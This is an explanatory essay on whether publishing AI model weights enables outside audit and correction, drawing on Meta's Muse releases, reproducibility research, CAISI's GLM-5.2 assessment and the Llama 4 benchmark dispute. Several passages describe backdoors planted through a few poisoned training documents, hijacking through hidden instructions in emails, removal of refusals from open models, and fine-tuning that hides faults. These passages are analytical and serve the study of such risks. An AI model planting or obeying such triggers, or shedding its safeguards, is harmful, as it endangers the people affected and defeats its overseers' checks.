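# The transparency and accountability argument for open AI models

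## The argument, its advocates and what can be opened

The transparency and accountability argument is one of the main reasons people give for publishing AI models instead of keeping them behind a company's website or app. Its advocates hold that once anyone can download a model, people outside the company can audit it (check the model, or the developer's claims about it), repeat experiments on it and report what they find, so the public need not rely on the company's word about safety. They usually have other reasons for favouring open models, such as lower prices, competition and national advantage, which matter here mainly because they help explain who makes the argument and when.

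### What a developer can publish

A language model consists of a very large list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a developer runs training code on a body of data, much of it text, and the code adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Someone who has the finished weights can run the model, alter it and observe its internal computations, but cannot tell directly from the weights which documents the developer used for training or discarded.

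Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's website, app or programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a fully open model releases its weights, all or most of its training data, and the code and documentation used to build it.

In October 2026, Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later an open-weight one, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the closed model as part of the company's most capable series, available through its programming interface. The weights of Muse Spark Open can be downloaded from public sites. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta also provided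 tools for running and adapting the model, but no training data. Users of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta opened in August, also do not get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

Open weights can come with restrictions. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found that the Muse Spark Open licence contains most of the restrictions that developers have tried in recent years. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, every user must accept a policy on permitted uses, and the terms also cover the model's outputs. The licence allows internal research. In Lambert's view, the policy on permitted uses alone puts the model far from open-source software in the strict sense. Advocates often say "open source" when they mean open-weight.

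Pythia, a family of models from 2023, is a well-known fully open example. Its developer, the non-profit research institute EleutherAI, published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) and the order in which the training data was used. Researchers can use these to investigate when a behaviour appeared during training and what data came just before it, which they cannot do with Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open.

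### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was early in arguing clearly that how much an audit can find depends on what the auditor can access, a point that advocates of open models tend to assume. Black-box access only allows an auditor to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access extends to the weights and internal computations, which also allows fine-tuning (training the model further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, code, logs and internal test results.

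The kinds of release and the kinds of access line up roughly as follows.

| Model | What outsiders get | Access | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers to the inputs they send | Black-box | Standard test questions; attempts by hand to provoke a failure |
| Open-weight | The weights | White-box | Automated searches for failures; study of internal computations; fine-tuning |
| Fully open | Weights, most or all training data, code, documentation | White-box and much of outside-the-box | All of the above; tracing a fault to the data or the method |

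The last row matches only loosely, because a developer can publish a model's data and code and still withhold its internal test results or details of how people use it.

Black-box access gives an auditor too little. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Tests built on such guesses do not reliably catch rare failures, and Casper and colleagues count backdoors among these. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only under a particular trigger. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot study the model separately from any filter the company has placed around it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

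White-box access eases these problems. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search systematically for failures. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful capabilities that the model does not normally display. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that the outside audits they knew of for leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

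Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access to models, which isn't quite a case for publishing weights. They spend a section on technical, physical and legal ways to grant this access without leaks. One is "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy the weights. By their account, this permits every white-box technique they list except copying.

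### The argument in four steps

The case for release is a chain of four claims:

1. **Access.** Release gives outsiders access to the model.
2. **Checks.** That access allows checks that a closed model does not.
3. **Findings.** Outsiders make those checks, and they find faults.
4. **Correction.** The findings lead someone to correct the faults.

The claims need different sorts of evidence. Whether release gives access depends on what the developer has released, so the answer differs between Muse Spark Open and Pythia. The claim about checks is technical, and Casper and colleagues give good grounds for it. The claim about findings depends on whether people with the skill, computing power and motive examine the model. If nobody does, release has not made it any better audited than a closed one.

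Accountability requires an identifiable party who must answer for a model's faults and whom others can compel to correct them. A researcher who publishes a fault makes the model more transparent, but hasn't held anyone to account if no one fixes it.

Advocates rely heavily on a precedent from software to support the claims about findings and correction. Open-source programmers publish their source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program, and anyone may read it, report an error or propose a fix. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond popularised the idea that with enough eyes on the code, no bug stays hidden for long. Under this "many eyes" idea, more readers find more errors, which they or the project's maintainers then fix. The AI Alliance's *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI* applies the idea directly to AI. It credits openness with quicker detection and repair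 of bugs and vulnerabilities, and treats open source as the proven way to make software secure. The parallel is imperfect because no one can read a model's weights line by line, as a programmer can read source code.

### Mozilla's statement and EleutherAI's reasons

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered the broadest early coalition for the argument. In one week of autumn 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the British government held its AI Safety Summit. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mozilla complained that the talk around these events had offered only a choice between unbridled optimism and existential fear. It presented its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* as an alternative, which drew 1,821 signatures.

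The signatories set out three aims: to speed up the understanding of AI's risks and harms through independent research, to increase public scrutiny and accountability, and to lower barriers for newcomers building responsible AI. To increase scrutiny, they proposed helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, which is different from publishing weights. Their proposal is sensible if findings are to lead to correction, because regulators, unlike researchers, can compel a company to act.

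They also conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The statement is about a page long and cites no cases, so readers have to take its claim about history on trust.

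The signatories included Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, and academics from Columbia, Berkeley, Princeton and other universities. They acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and called for a range of approaches "from open source to open science". A signature therefore shows support for openness in general, but is little evidence of whether the signatory would have published the weights of any particular system.

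EleutherAI had been publishing models for more than two years by then. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper without releasing its weights. In a 2021 essay, which InfoQ (2021) credits to Leahy, EleutherAI explained why it planned to release such a model. It argued that some important safety research is possible only with access to a large trained model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the model itself, and some capabilities worth studying appear only at large scale. The group also argued that researchers without money should be able to do this work before models become truly dangerous.

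This is a strong form of the argument's second claim, about checks. The rest of the essay makes a separate argument, that withholding models is futile. EleutherAI said that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. "Security through obscurity is not security," the group wrote, and it compared selling access through an interface in the name of safety to theatre. A reader could accept that withholding models is futile and still doubt that outside scrutiny makes them safer, or accept the second claim and doubt the first.

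EleutherAI also limited which models it would release. It judged models of GPT-3's scale safe enough partly because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. It would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Muse Spark Open has less than a thousandth as many parameters. But size is only a proxy for capability, and models far smaller than a quadrillion parameters can now do things GPT-3 could not. This makes EleutherAI's limit harder to apply than it seemed in 2021.

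The group's reasoning has otherwise changed little. In a statement to the US Senate, Biderman said that withholding models like GPT-3 had stifled research on their capabilities, limitations and biases. On its current mission page, EleutherAI calls it crucial that independent researchers can study increasingly powerful systems, and objects to leaving decisions about them to the employees of a few companies. It now also works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models, which suggests it takes the risks of release more seriously than the talk of theatre implied.

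### What Meta opened and what it kept

Meta has also made the argument, though its own practice has shifted more than once. It began releasing its Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open source the path forward for AI. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he argued that open source is good for Meta and for developers, and that it is also safer. He based the safety claim on the precedent of software, saying that open systems are more transparent, so more people can scrutinise them.

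A year later he was more guarded, writing in a memo on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model of a new family. It kept the model proprietary and promised open ones later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

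The open models came in August, beginning with Muse Glimmer and accompanied by a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, read the move partly as an attempt to regain momentum after recent Meta models had fallen short of rivals' systems. Zuckerberg's case for openness now emphasized the danger of a few institutions controlling AI. He said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raise, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He added that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. That would be a form of accountability, but it would come from a body attached to the company and would not depend on anyone downloading the models.

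The pair of launches followed in October. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. So the public can inspect one of Meta's weaker models but not its strongest. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and Lambert thinks it is most likely a modified Muse Spark 1.2, released after version 1.3 was already out. A fault or safeguard that researchers find in it may therefore be absent from the versions Meta serves to its own customers.

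Still, the release provides some of the benefits that advocates of open models promise. Meta said it had found "strong safeguards" when testing Muse Spark Open and would publish a full evaluation report. Anyone with the hardware can try to break those safeguards by fine-tuning the model, without waiting for the report or asking permission. Outsiders can do the same to Muse Wonder only if Meta lets them.

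### The July 2026 letter

By the summer of 2026 the argument had become part of a trade dispute. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the world's most capable models, and policymakers in Washington began to debate restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. On 24 July a group of companies led by Microsoft responded with an open letter to policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026).

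Most of the letter is about access, competition and customers' control over their own technology. The signatories turn to safety about halfway through. They argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the model over time. Their evidence is again open-source software, which they say showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. They ask for public investment in shared datasets but do not ask developers to disclose the data behind their own models.

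The signatories also admit that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They treat this loss of control as a risk to weigh against the benefits for cyber defence. But it also complicates the software precedent and their own claim that openness leads to correction, because a developer can publish a corrected model but cannot withdraw the faulty copies people already have or make them switch.

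The letter appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft put the figure above 270 a day later, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The longer list includes EleutherAI, Mozilla and Meta. It also includes OpenAI and Google, which were absent at first and keep their best models closed, so signing evidently does not commit signatories to opening anything. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not sign and published its own position three days later, stressing misuse.

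Most of the signatories have money at stake. *35家公司联名* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that chip makers, cloud providers and application companies all lose if every AI task has to pass through the interfaces of a few laboratories, which could then set prices and hold the data. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) points out that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they had led in setting up. These interests don't make the claim about transparency false, but a long list of companies that want cheap models they can control is weak evidence that outsiders find the faults in those models, and even weaker evidence that anyone fixes them.

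## What outsiders can check once the weights are public

Researchers who study language models have a more precise reason for wanting weights than the companies behind the July letter gave. They want others to be able to repeat an experiment on the same model and get the same result, which is often impossible when a company can change or withdraw the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine what a researcher has to assume about a model before drawing a conclusion from its outputs. They find that outsiders usually cannot check those assumptions for a closed model. One of the ten, Catherine Arnett, works at EleutherAI, but their argument depends only on what an experiment can establish, not on whether companies ought to publish weights.

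### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues begin with versioning. A company can update a model behind the same name, sometimes without announcing it. When they wrote, OpenAI offered three dated versions of its GPT-4o model, and the default could change with each release. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people who send the same question may not be testing the same system. When the company eventually retires the model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. A company could largely solve this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping that version available and giving credible assurances that it would do both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all of this.

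Anyone who downloads open weights can keep an unchanged copy. Results can still differ between machines because hardware, software and quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) all affect the output. Researchers therefore also need to report these details, which companies rarely disclose for closed models.

Even if a company froze its closed model, researchers would still face what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which part of a system produced a result. A chatbot is a language model inside a larger system, which may include hidden instructions from the company, filters, web search and other tools. A system with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the language model inside it, so a good score doesn't show that the model itself can add. Whether a refusal came from the model or a filter matters to anyone planning to put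 the model into another product, because the filter may not come with it. A researcher who has the weights can run the model without the rest of the system.

The remaining problem is that a chatbot shows only the words the language model picked, and not the probabilities it computed for every possible next word in order to pick them. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has some grasp of the physical world can use those probabilities. For example, she can give the model a story in which a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead, then compare the probability of "leaves", an odd but workable filling, with that of "water". The model may pick neither word, and then its answer alone doesn't show which of the two was more probable.

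Probabilities also have practical uses. A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis needs to know how confident the model is in it. Asking the model only produces more text, which may not match the probabilities it computed. Some companies return probabilities for the words a model has produced, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that lets researchers get the probability of a word they choose or see any of its internal computations.

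### Which research needs weights, and which needs more

These problems affect some kinds of research much more than others. Michaelov and colleagues' conclusions come out roughly as follows.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Producing an answer that others can check, such as a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
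| Measuring how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if, in addition, researchers can separate the model from the system around it | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the company supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal computations | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

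An auditor doesn't need the weights to show that a chatbot can produce a dangerous answer, because getting it to produce one is enough. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and even think closed products are often the right thing to study when the question is how AI affects the public, since those are the products people use. Auditors have much more trouble showing that a fault is rare, that an update has removed it, or that one company's model is safer than another's. Companies like to make these sorts of claims about safety, but outsiders can't verify them reliably on a system that may change next week.

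The "yes" answers for open weights slightly overstate what researchers can check. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, and researchers can't tell which from the weights alone. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise researchers to use fully open models, such as Pythia, where they can. Researchers often need a fully open model to study how training data shaped a model's behaviour.

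### The prime-number experiment

A dispute from 2023 shows what researchers lose when a company withdraws a closed model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked each model whether a number such as 17077 was prime, and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no.

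The researchers first tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. It correctly identified 97.6 per cent of them as prime in March and 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took the result as confirmation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the test could not support this reading. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100 per cent on a list of only primes, and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) scores zero, even if neither can tell the two apart. So they ran the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 had shifted the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded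 that the models' behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of capability. Even when the March version of GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it listed the divisors to try and then wrote that none worked, without doing the divisions.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" about 99 per cent of the time, which gives a score near 50 per cent on an evenly split list. It had also stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to about four. GPT-3.5 had improved partly because by June it reasoned before answering, whereas in March it tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to "Yes".

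Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the original test, but the revised figures don't fit their account of the March GPT-4 well. In the revised test, that version correctly labelled about 70 per cent of the composites, which a model that nearly always answers "prime" could not do. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March GPT-4 may therefore have recognised composites with small factors and guessed at the rest.

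If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could test this explanation today by running both versions on both lists and looking at the probabilities behind each answer. But OpenAI shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 on 13 September 2024, according to its *Deprecations*, and the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. It scheduled the June version's shutdown for 23 October 2026, but its newer list of upcoming retirements no longer includes that version. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange access after a shutdown, but an ordinary researcher can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' answers, so others can still reanalyse those answers, but they can't ask the retired models new questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor did while OpenAI was still running them.

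Outsiders could detect the change with only black-box access, but they could not establish its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor thought fine-tuning was the likely explanation, which is plausible, though only OpenAI could have confirmed it.

### Whether researchers use the access

Scientists used open-weight models heavily before chatbots became popular. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues found in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) that 78 per cent of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open, many of them image models. From 2020 to 2023, however, scientists' use of closed models grew by 423 per cent a year, compared with 24 per cent for open ones, as they began using large language models.

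*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) has more recent figures. Dunivin searched about 21 million papers for the names of language models and found matches in 339,787. Many were false matches, such as papers where "Solar" meant the kind of energy and not the language model. Dunivin used automated classifiers to remove these, along with papers that mentioned a model without using it and statements disclosing that a chatbot had helped with the work. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The total is approximate because the classifier that separated use from mention agreed with its reference labels only 89 per cent of the time.

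In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of papers that used a single model family chose an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one open-weight family. The lower figure is the better guide to what researchers prefer, because researchers comparing many models tend to include open ones anyway. Still, the share of single-family papers that used OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026.

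Much of the growth came from Chinese models. Among papers that used a single open-weight model family, half used Alibaba's Qwen and about 60 per cent used Chinese models, including Qwen. Use of Meta's Llama fell between 2025 and 2026. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent for papers with no visible link to China. The chances of using a non-Chinese open-weight model were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent respectively.

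Researchers at Chinese institutions did not favour open models from elsewhere, as they should have if a commitment to openness explained the pattern. Dunivin thinks researchers choose models for their combination of capability, price and language performance, and warns against reading the growth as a turn towards open science. The ability to reproduce a result "neither creates incentives for replication nor ensures that it occurs". This seriously qualifies the argument for release. A sociologist who uses Qwen to sort survey answers makes the study easier for others to repeat, but does not audit Qwen by doing so.

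Not everyone who might want to check a model can afford to run it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers and found growing reliance on models available only through a company's interface in the Global South, the group of countries with the least public funding. Among papers there that engaged with AI models, the share relying on such models rose from 0.4 to 10.0 per cent. Shared facilities can help. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service that gives researchers free access to the internal computations of widely used open-weight models.

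*Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about existing models from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It classed a finding as interventional if researchers had deliberately changed something in the model, for example by cutting down part of its weights, and recorded the effect. There was a wide range of interventional findings for open-weight models but almost none for closed ones.

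The result is unsurprising given that definition, because nobody can alter the inside of a model they don't have. With the weights, researchers can run better experiments by changing the model. Yet most of the catalogue's findings on open models were also correlational, meaning that researchers had done the easier work of measuring and comparing things without changing the model. The compilers call this concerning, since a correlation reveals little about why a model behaves as it does. Interventions may be even rarer in the field as a whole, because the compilers examined only the 15 per cent or so of papers that ranked highest in a keyword search, and the keywords included terms for studying a model's internals.

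### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2 and Llama 4

Outsiders have nonetheless used public weights to find things that a developer left out or described misleadingly. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, along with strong results on coding tests. It reported nothing about the model's skill at cyberattacks, the strength of its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded the weights and ran the missing tests on its own servers within about three weeks.

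CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for hacking help, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's code, where the requests showed no sign of bad intent. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. However, it resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in the comparison.

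Z.ai had also placed GLM-5.2's capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on its own private software-engineering test. Z.ai was referring to standard coding tests, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a buyer who had read only Z.ai's announcement would have overestimated the model.

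CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a black box and could have done so through Z.ai's interface, just as it put the same kinds of questions to closed American models through theirs. But having the weights let it test a fixed version without Z.ai's cooperation. For its capability tests of closed American models, by contrast, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. It warned that tests through Z.ai's interface might give different results, particularly on safeguards. It also noted that users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but it did not test a version with them removed.

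Outsiders can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the CAISI tests whose questions are public, but not the hijacking, safeguard or private coding tests, because CAISI has not published those questions. Anyone who suspects an American agency of being hard on a Chinese model therefore has to take part of the assessment on trust, even though the model is open. The assessment includes no response from Z.ai and no report of a correction to the model.

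The dispute over Llama 4 concerned how Meta described its results. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model and entered a version of it in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The entry had "Experimental" in its name, but according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta did not make clear that the results belonged to a different version from the one people could download. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that, in the published comparisons, the customised model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers.

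LMArena then ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

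The public weights let LMArena rank the model Meta had actually released. They could not have revealed what Meta had done to the customised version, and the evidence for that came from LMArena's records of that version's answers. LMArena was able to correct the ranking and tighten its rules for developers because it ran the leaderboard, whereas CAISI had no such control over GLM-5.2.

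## What stays hidden even in an open model

Published weights are the end product of training and come with no account of how the developer arrived at them. Some of the bluntest criticism of open-weight models on this point comes from people who want more openness. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, agrees with the instinct behind the July letter but thinks the letter doesn't go far enough. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls such a release "open distribution" rather than an open model, because people can run the model on their own machines but still can't see what went into it or why it behaves as it does.

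### What the weights leave out

Landay wants developers to release their code, their tools and their training data, or at least a thorough account of the data that outsiders can audit. The Open Source Initiative maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) similarly asks for the training code and either the data or a detailed description of how the developer built the dataset. Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the fully open Olmo models, goes further. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists data, code, methods, checkpoints, test results and documentation among the things the institute publishes and thinks researchers need.

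An auditor who has the data can search it for a particular sentence, but if she has only a description of the data, she has to trust that the developer left nothing out.

Landay says that outsiders with this material could study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions and audit how fairly the data represents different groups. Ai2 points to research already done with Olmo. A team from Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, for example, examined whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their information supposedly ends, match the information they rely on. In a study that the Open Source Initiative cites, researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it.

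Most of this is research into how models learn, and only some of it tests developers' claims. In the most useful example for an auditor, researchers from Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

Few developers publish this much. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen fully open models, including Olmo, Pythia and Switzerland's Apertus, though some of their developers held back part of the data. The paper also explains why other developers hesitate. Training data often contains copyrighted or personal material, and publishing it gives anyone who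 wants to sue proof that the material was there. High-quality private data improves models, but its owners are unlikely to let a developer publish it.

Weights don't reveal how thoroughly a developer tested a model, either. Tests designed for closed models can assume that the company's filters and refusals will stay in place, but anyone who downloads a model can alter it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats tests on deliberately altered models as necessary for judging the real risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to the risks that set them apart from closed ones. It reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and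 April 2026 and found that one met all four standards and most met none.

A model can fail these standards without being dangerous, since they concern how people evaluate it. But the result counts against the expectation that developers who release their weights will also be open about safety testing. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two months after the review's cut-off, fits the same pattern, since CAISI supplied the missing safety tests.

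### Where the comparison with software breaks down

More disclosure would meet the objections so far, but Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that it would not be enough, because even people who have a model's weights, data and code must trust its developer. They base this on a review of existing research and consider the most users could do, not whether anyone would make the effort.

They start with a check that a careful user of open-source software can make. A compiler translates source code into the program that people run. If the programmers have set things up for it, a user can compile the published code herself and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program she downloaded. If the two match, she knows that the program came from the code that she and others can read.

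For a language model, the weights correspond to the finished program, and the training data and code correspond to the source. To make the same comparison, the user would have to retrain the model, which hardly anyone can afford. Even if she could, her weights would almost certainly differ from the published ones, because large training runs don't produce exactly the same result twice. She should expect a mismatch even if the developer is honest, so she can't treat it as evidence of dishonesty. A developer could therefore publish clean data, train on something slightly different and run little risk of exposure.

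Faults in models are also harder to fix than faults in ordinary software. A programmer can usually repair a security flaw by changing a few lines and sending out an update, but nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change. Developers can fine-tune the model to stop the behaviour, but this sometimes just hides it better. Retraining from scratch is more reliable, but too expensive to do for every fault. Companies with closed models have the same problem, but they can put a filter in front of the model while they work on a fix. The developer of an open model can publish a filter but can't make anyone use it.

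A fault in an open model may also harm people who don't use it. A flaw in a program mostly endangers whoever runs it, so users have a reason to install the fix, and each one who does leaves attackers with fewer targets. But if someone can trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and the attacker has a reason to keep the faulty version. Updating honest users' copies doesn't protect those victims. This is a serious problem for the claim that findings lead to correction, because in software, correction depends largely on users who want to protect themselves.

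Finally, nobody can read weights as they can read source code, and publishing the training data doesn't make up for this, because there is far too much of it to inspect closely, even with automated tools. An attacker may need only a few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and can disguise them. Even an auditor who finds these documents will have trouble proving that the developer wrote them. Developers collect text from the web, where anybody could have posted the documents, so full openness may still leave nobody to hold to account.

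Even when a model counts as fully open, its developer has often trained it on text generated by less open models, and it can pick up traits from those models. The developer can publish all of that text without knowing which traits it passed on.

Open-source software is also a weaker precedent than advocates suggest. Zingg and colleagues cite flaws in open-source code that went unnoticed for years, and a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter are right that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, but their argument depends on transparency generally making models safer, and the evidence from software doesn't show that it has this general effect.

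### How far verifiable training has got

Engineers have made progress on one of these problems, the difficulty of repeating a training run exactly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the way computers round numbers. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 101. Different chips split long sums up in different ways, and training involves an enormous number of these sums, so tiny discrepancies build up into different weights.

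The team, from the company Gensyn, wrote software that does every sum in the same order on every supported chip. They also fixed the order of the training data and computed all random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, so that any machine would draw the same ones. They used this setup to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and published its data, code and a digital fingerprint of its state at each step. Someone with a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer can replay a step and check that the result matches to the last bit.

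This costs about five times as much as ordinary training. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable Olmo model, and OPEN-1B scores lower than that model on standard tests. It is also tiny by current standards. Muse Spark Open has about 500 times as many weights. Zingg and colleagues accept that the method works for small models but say it is not yet efficient enough for leading ones.

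No ordinary machine could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps and pool their results. At the batch size they give for the main phase, the run has roughly 85,000 steps. Volunteers who checked a random one per cent of them would have a one per cent chance of catching a single doctored step. The scheme therefore needs many people to do dull work and trust each other's reports. The library that fixes the arithmetic is proprietary, so an auditor may still have to trust some of Gensyn's software.

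A complete replay would prove that the published data and method produced the published weights, which no one can show for Olmo or Pythia. It would not prove that the data is harmless. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases. A poisoned document in the published data would also pass every check.

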